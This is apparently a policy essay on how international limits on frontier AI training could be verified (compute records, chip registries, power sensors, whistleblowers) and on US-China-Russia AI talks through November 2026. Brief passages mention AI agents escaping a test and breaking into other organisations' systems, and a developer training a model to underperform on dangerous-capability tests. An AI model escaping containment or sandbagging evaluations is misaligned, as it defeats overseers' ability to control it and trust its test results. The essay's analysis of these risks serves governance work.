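Once inspectors know about a data center, they can count the chips, install cameras and make sure that machines meant to be off stay off. If nothing else resolves their doubts, cutting power to the whole building is crude but reliable. New START inspectors occasionally visited declared military bases, whereas an AI agreement would probably need people or devices watching private companies' computers all the time.

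A person walking between the racks can't see what the chips are computing, so most recent proposals rely on records. The procedure that Harack and colleagues describe, with the reruns that several other proposals add, works roughly like this:

1. During training, the developer's computers turn the program, the data and the model into short codes, which the inspectors keep. The codes don't reveal the material, but they no longer match if anyone alters it.
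2. The developer declares what it trained and how many operations it used.
3. It later sends the full records to a neutral data center that both governments built and guard together. Computers there compare the records with the codes and rerun parts of the training.
4. The inspectors learn only whether the developer kept to the rules.

An accurate record of one training run doesn't prove that there wasn't another. Inspectors would therefore use power meters and other sensors to compare the declared work with all the work the data center could have done. If a site has 100,000 chips and their estimate is accurate to within 5 percent, the developer could use 5,000 chips for something else without anyone noticing. The developer might also design data and code so that a fake record passes the test, and researchers haven't found a dependable way to prevent this.

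Verification could also rely on the chips themselves. Some leading AI chips already have "confidential computing" features, which can help prove what program a chip ran without exposing the data. But the United States and China would each have to trust chips from the other's companies, such as Huawei and Nvidia, and nobody can check the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues estimate that any new built-in feature would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI chips.

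They are more hopeful about separate devices that record the traffic between chips. Engineers could make these with older, simpler technology that both countries can inspect, perhaps after only several months of focused work. Mauricio Baker had moved to RAND by the time he and four co-authors wrote the more cautious *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). They expect that cheats could get around both built-in features and separate devices until researchers make substantial progress. One unsolved problem they list is how to confirm from network traffic that a group of chips ran only the program its owner declared.

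Both teams think governments could eventually check large data centers with confidence, but Miles Brundage is an author of both reports, so their conclusions aren't independent.

### People who know

Whistleblower programs need no new technology, and governments could start them almost immediately. An engineer who knows about a forbidden training run can report it, whether the run is in a declared data center or a hidden one. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies in their answers.

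Nobody knows how well whistleblowing would expose a secret AI project. Baker and colleagues say it depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are. The Soviet biological weapons program stayed secret for years despite its huge staff. An AI project might need far fewer people, and a Chinese engineer who wanted to report one would have to consider the risk to his family.

The weaker methods can be combined. Suppose, for illustration, that in a given year whistleblowers have a 30 percent chance of exposing a secret data center, spies 40 percent and satellites 20 percent. If these chances are independent, all three methods fail about 34 percent of the time, which leaves a 66 percent chance of exposure. Nuclear inspectors aim for at least a 90 percent chance of detection when they check declared stocks of the most sensitive material. The chance of exposing the data center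 would be lower than 66 percent if the same precautions defeated several methods, since a government that keeps a site secret from foreign spies will also watch its own staff closely for whistleblowers.

### What governments could check now

*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, by Akash Wasil and colleagues, sorts methods by how much cooperation they require. Satellites and spies need little or none, inspections need permission, and special hardware needs rules about how companies build or equip their chips. Governments already have the first kind, but it can't reveal much about what happens inside a data center. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 how far different agreements would be verifiable:

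| Kind of agreement | If governments started today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share chips or knowledge about AI risks | Yes, if the giver accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centers compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

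Most proposals to limit frontier AI depend on regulating what data centers compute. A table by Harack and colleagues gives a five-year timeline for verification. If serious work had begun when the table was published, those five years would have ended in 2030, the year superintelligence arrives in the AI Futures Project's scenario unless governments delay it. The text accompanying the table gives a slightly more optimistic estimate of "a few years." In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still described the solutions for monitoring known chips and tracking new ones as unfinished.

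A government that wanted an agreement sooner would have to accept cruder checks. For example, it could require companies to switch off some of their chips, since an inspector can confirm that a chip is off far more easily than they can determine what it is computing. But this would also stop harmless work, so companies would resist it more.

### The same model on fewer chips

Cheating is harder to catch when it takes fewer chips. Training a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, would take about 32,000 chips running for 90 days. A chip like the H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, but developers get only 40 percent of that in practice. Each chip therefore does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 3.1 × 10^21 in 90 days.

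Now suppose that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Scher and his co-authors at MIRI estimate. After two years, a developer can train an equally capable model with a ninth of the operations, so it needs only about 3,600 chips:

| Years later | Operations needed | Chips needed for 90 days | Power | Could satellite images reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 32 MW | Probably |
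| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 11,000 | 11 MW | Borderline |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 3.6 MW | Probably not |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 | 1.2 MW | Very unlikely |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 400 | 0.4 MW | Very unlikely |

In little more than a year, a project that satellites could probably find today would be too small for them to detect. At 2025 prices, the chips would cost about $1 billion at the start and $110 million two years later, so many more governments and companies could afford to cheat. After two years, a developer willing to run the chips for a year instead of 90 days would need only about 900 of them. Better chips would reduce all of these numbers further.

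Inspectors would need an extremely accurate count of AI chips. If they accounted for 99.9 percent of the world's 20.2 million, about 20,000 would still be missing. A single group holding all of the missing chips would not have enough for the original training run, but two years later it would have enough for five such runs at once.

A fixed threshold therefore covers less and less. To keep covering models as capable as those it covered at first, a limit of 10^26 operations would have to fall to 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and to 10^24 after a little more than four. MIRI's draft treaty would set its ban at 10^24 from the start. Governments that signed a fairly relaxed agreement would have to either let it become ineffective or make it very strict.

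Nuclear inspectors face a mild version of this problem. They assume a country needs 8 kilograms of plutonium for a bomb, but critics think between an eighth and a half of that might be enough. At the rate in the example, AI would become eight times more efficient in less than two years.

A lower threshold would prohibit more training but be harder to verify. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals that would ban training runs above 10^27 operations. A run of that size would take about 320,000 of the chips in the example, which would be very hard to hide, but the ban would permit a run twice as large as Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. MIRI's ban at 10^24 operations would stop much more, but a cheat could break it with about 320 chips, which would fit in four shipping containers.

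The example may be too pessimistic, because efficiency might improve more slowly if developers could no longer run large experiments, and a secret project might not know the best methods. MIRI would also restrict research on efficiency, although a ban on research is even harder to verify than a ban on data centers.

The longer governments wait to start a chip registry, the more unregistered chips inspectors would have to search for. Once a registry records every new chip, they have to search only for those that companies bought earlier, which gradually become outdated. This supports Baker's advice to start with an incomplete system. Even if the two countries never agreed on a limit, Washington could use the registry to catch smugglers.

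### Scattered chips, military sites and finished models

A cheat could spread its chips across many sites. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centers with little loss of speed. The 3,600 chips in the example could then sit in 36 containers, each using about as much power as an ordinary mid-size business. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers use at least that much power, and millions of other businesses do too.

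A country that broke an agreement could scatter its chips across many sites. That is a good reason to track the chips instead of looking for buildings, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends. Scattering the chips would also create risks for the country, because more sites mean more deliveries and more people who might talk.

Katzke and Futerman expect verification to be easier than this. They argue that a superintelligence project would be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI, and that inspections have historically succeeded under those conditions. They are probably right about a giant national project built for one purpose. But a company with a million chips could divert 3,600 of them, well under 1 percent, inside a data center that serves ordinary customers. Whether that is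 enough to matter depends on how much compute superintelligence takes, which nobody knows.

Limits on AI would be harder to verify at military sites, because armed forces will want to use AI without showing a rival what they use it for. If an agreement exempted these sites, a government could move a forbidden project onto a base. The United States and the Soviet Union did tell each other where their nuclear weapons were based, so military secrecy doesn't always prevent disclosure. Each also examined the other's inspection equipment before letting inspectors bring it in. But an enemy could use a data center's disclosed location to target it, and AI companies' buildings could be easier to destroy than missile silos.

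Harack and colleagues suggest that researchers explore data centers built in containers. Inspectors could check a container, and the army could then move it to a secret location with monitoring equipment inside. The idea is ingenious, but generals may object to having a device from a rival's inspectors on their most sensitive computers. In the meantime, governments could avoid putting AI data centers next to secret weapons, so that a later inspection would reveal fewer secrets. Inspections could also lapse in a crisis. The START I treaty allowed either country to suspend nearly the whole inspection system while it dispersed its nuclear forces for survival, so the checks could have stopped when each side was most afraid.

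Limits on how people use AI are harder to check than limits on training. Training a frontier model takes months and thousands of chips, but a finished model can cause harm while running on far fewer. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that use thousands of chips for months, and warn that small-scale use could go undetected within the margin of error of power sensors. Features built into chips and network devices might work better, by keeping a model encrypted so that only monitored chips could run it. Encryption wouldn't help once someone had stolen an unencrypted copy or published the model.

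An agreement could require developers to test their models for dangerous abilities. Inspectors might be able to confirm that a developer ran the agreed tests on the right model, but they would have more trouble agreeing on what the results meant. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, and that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful behavior before it happens. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests.

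AI weapons present most of these difficulties at once. Inspectors can't learn what a drone can do by counting chips in data centers, and no army wants a rival to examine its weapons' software. Even if an army allowed an inspection, it could load different software hours later.

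## What the rivals have agreed on AI so far

The United States, China and Russia haven't agreed on any limits on AI, so inspectors have nothing to verify yet. The United States and China have agreed to talk, and have made a few statements about keeping humans in control. Some people hope these steps will lead to limits, as talks between the superpowers eventually did, while others suspect that governments are talking in order to delay limits.

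The steps are easier to judge by what they require of governments. Communication requires them only to talk, a norm describes how they should behave, and a limit restricts what they may build or do.

### The first steps

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. It warned that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised cooperation on understanding the risks. The United States and China both signed, a year after Washington had restricted China's supply of advanced chips. Russia didn't take part. The declaration was so general that it's hard to say what would violate it. The next day, a smaller group of governments and companies that didn't include China agreed to cooperate on testing models before release.

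In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first official talks on AI. The Americans complained that China was misusing AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. They issued no joint statement, and the two governments held no second round before President Biden left office.

Biden and Xi did better in Lima that November, when they agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This norm required them to give up very little, since no president wants a computer to start a nuclear war without his approval. It also covers only the decision, so an AI system could still misread radar data and give a president a false warning of incoming missiles. Neither government offered the other any way to check compliance. The statement still has some value, because a general who wanted to automate nuclear launches would now have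 to ask his president to break a public commitment.

### The incident channel

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed that their governments would hold talks on it, according to a Chinese spokesman in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, writes that both governments claimed to have secured stability at the summit, but that in their accounts of it Washington promoted deals and Beijing a doctrine.

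Chinese state media and commentators said the Americans wanted to talk about AI because they feared China was getting ahead, according to Asia Times (2026). American officials say the United States is ahead. If each government thinks the other is negotiating out of weakness, neither has much reason to offer concessions.

In September the two presidents met in Washington and agreed on more specific steps. A White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits. Despite its name, the dialogue is about AI in general. CBS News reported that the two governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications.

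Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the fact sheet doesn't define "incident". Before the summit, the Americans had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it also isn't clear what each side would tell the other.

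The channel could still be useful. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chinese investigators would see an attack coming from American computers. A prompt call from Washington might persuade Beijing not to retaliate. But Beijing might not believe it, because a government that had ordered a real attack could also claim that its AI had escaped.

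Washington would also have to know about the break-in, and a company can miss one, as Anthropic did at first. Congress hasn't required AI companies to report such incidents. A federal reporting law would make the channel more useful, and even someone very worried about China could accept that argument for domestic regulation.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he hoped the next summit would go further and expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be worth more than another statement about human control, because any later limit on dangerous abilities would need tests that both governments trusted. They could begin working on those tests without giving up any AI,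 but they would have to choose carefully what to share, because a good test of whether a model can attack a power grid could also help someone train a model to do it.

Bessent still described the alert channel as one the two sides had agreed to establish, so it probably wasn't working yet. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Six days later the Commerce Department announced its new restrictions on chips in overseas data centers, and two Chinese ministries objected.

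Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. There was hand-holding and a brief hug, but the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two governments then gave different accounts of what the presidents had said about AI:

- *The American account.* Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes," according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne. He added that AI shouldn't be autonomous "for major military actions."
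- *The Chinese account.* Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control," according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

These accounts are compatible, but Bessent was talking about war, while Xi's sentence also covers civilian AI and could apply to the loss of control that people fear from superintelligence. Xi was saying what the two countries *should* do, though, and China had used nearly the same words in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, so he doesn't seem to have conceded anything new.

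Bessent's account also contains two different rules, one about "any military decisions" and one about "major military actions." A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles by itself would break the first but might not break the second. Neither rule defines human involvement. An officer who approves 200 targets in an hour because a computer recommended them is involved in some sense. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warns in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. He says China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies.

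VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement. The evidence for it is mostly Bessent's own account. American diplomats mentioned the meeting at UN talks in Geneva that week but said only that the presidents had *discussed* the need for human control over autonomous weapons, according to RBC-Ukraine, which cites The Guardian.

On the same day, Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI." But he said that AI had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be very careful in managing" them (The Daily Jagran, 2026). Back in Washington the next day, he said that the United States and China could establish safeguards together, and that "whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026).

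These remarks are consistent, because Trump will make promises to Xi but won't accept an international body with power over American companies. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had likewise warned in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance," as Stan reports. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want joint management of the risks while it keeps its technological advantage. That is a reasonable aim for Washington, but it makes an agreement less attractive to Beijing, and the Soviet Union had a similar objection to the Baruch Plan.

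The two governments could still put an agreement on AI in writing. They agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability," according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Tariffs may dominate that meeting, and the United States has already asked the G20 not to govern AI.

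### What China proposes instead

China's public proposals focus on widening access to AI and don't include a slowdown. In July, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Xi urged countries to use open-source AI and offered to help developing nations build their AI abilities. He warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices" and said that AI shouldn't be "a solo performance by a single country." China also formed AI partnerships there with 28 countries, most of them in the developing world. At a later summit of the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies, Xi proposed a shared open-source AI community and a cloud platform.

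These proposals would spread AI faster. They suit a country that is a few months behind and wants customers for its models, although they may also help places that can't afford American ones. A slowdown would be harder for China to accept if it preserved the American lead. Widespread open models would also make later limits harder to enforce.

China risks little by sounding more cooperative than the United States. It says it favors international governance of AI, and because the United States refuses to negotiate any, nobody finds out what China would accept. If an American president offered to cap training compute and let in inspectors, Chinese officials would have to say whether foreigners could visit Huawei's chip factories.

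### Russia and autonomous weapons

Russia isn't part of the American-Chinese dialogue. Its position on AI is clearest in UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human choosing them. These talks cover the use of AI in battle, so even a strict treaty might not limit the training of frontier models.

In 2023 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 5 for a resolution expressing concern about lethal autonomous weapons. The United States voted for it, Russia voted against it, and China abstained. The Russian delegate complained that the text would undermine a group of experts already working on the subject, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

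By December 2025 the United States had changed sides and joined Russia in voting against three General Assembly resolutions, on autonomous weapons, military AI and the use of AI in nuclear command systems (United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). China abstained on the first and didn't vote against the other two. All three passed easily, but such resolutions aren't binding.

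The nuclear resolution called for human control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined the United States in voting against it. The text covers whole command systems, not only the decision to fire, so their votes don't prove that they want machines to launch missiles. Still, the United States and China had jointly endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons a year earlier, and the United States then rejected a broader version that most countries supported. A norm endorsed by two presidents evidently does little to bind the next administration.

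The expert group that Russia defended works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons. Its 128 members can adopt a proposal only if all of them agree, so Russia can block proposals there that would pass in the General Assembly despite its opposition. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blamed the United States, India and Israel, as well as Russia, for stopping negotiations at the previous review conference.

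In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. This was progress, since governments can't restrict something they can't define. But RBC-Ukraine reported that month that American and Russian delegates in Geneva had spent about 15 hours amending a UN draft and had removed a requirement that a human check targets identified by AI before a strike. Bessent announced the Shenzhen understanding two months later.

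The next review conference opened in Geneva on November 16. Austria, Brazil and five other countries wanted to start negotiating rules on autonomous weapons. After a week the members agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument over two years. The experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement." Max Tegmark, an MIT researcher who campaigns for limits on AI, complained that countries had decided it was enough to talk "for the 14th year" (Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026)).

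Russia argues that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. It has a point, because deliberately attacking civilians is illegal whatever weapon an army uses. The International Committee of the Red Cross replies that autonomous weapons can be unpredictable in a way that a bullet isn't. A commander who doesn't know what a weapon will attack can't easily tell whether using it would be legal.

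Russia's behavior at the conference makes its argument look less sincere. Russia delayed the start by demanding limits on participation by the European Union and campaign groups, according to the Russian outlet The Insider. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russians dragged out the discussions in bad faith, while the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept. But the Americans didn't want a binding treaty either, and Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement.

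China was among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one. In 2021 it had called for a ban only on *using* such weapons, which would let it go on developing and producing them. Supporting a treaty is also easier when another country is likely to block it.

### Talking first, or talking instead

None of these steps limits what the United States, China or Russia may build.

| Step | Kind | Binding or checked? |
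|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Norm | Neither |
| Geneva talks, 2024 | Communication | Neither |
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear use, 2024 | Norm | Neither |
| Agreement in Beijing to hold talks, May 2026 | Communication | Neither |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Communication | Neither |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Norm, by the American account | Neither, and no published text |
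| CCW mandate on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Communication, with a limit possible later | No binding limit or inspections so far |

Rivalry evidently doesn't prevent countries from agreeing when they give up almost nothing by doing so. But none of these steps required a major sacrifice, so they are weak evidence about whether the three countries could agree to a measure that would, such as a cap on compute.

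A good argument for holding talks before negotiating limits is that officials need time to learn whom to call, agree on what words mean and accept each other's tests. MIRI, which wants a much stricter treaty than any government does, also recommends starting with small steps. The 1963 test ban is weaker evidence for talks first. The superpowers signed it only weeks after setting up their hotline, but they had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958, so the hotline can't explain much of their agreement.

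The suspicion that talks replace limits is more convincing for autonomous weapons than for frontier AI. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Those states could write a treaty on their own, as others did for landmines and cluster bombs, but many have kept waiting on a forum where Russia has a veto. The weakness of a separate treaty is that the United States, Russia and China may not join it, as they never joined the landmine and cluster bomb treaties.

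Neither government was offering a treaty on frontier AI, so the American-Chinese dialogue hasn't displaced one. It could still become a substitute later if officials cite it whenever someone proposes a limit, and Kratsios has more or less promised that it won't lead to global governance. His warning doesn't quite rule out a limit that only the two countries agree to and enforce on their own companies, although Trump's objection to "anything to control or stifle" the technology comes close.

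The dialogue's next results should help show which view is right. If the two governments agree on what counts as an incident, report one, and compare how they test dangerous models, they will have put in place some of what a limit on AI would require. It would be much less encouraging if a fifth meeting produced only another sentence about human control.
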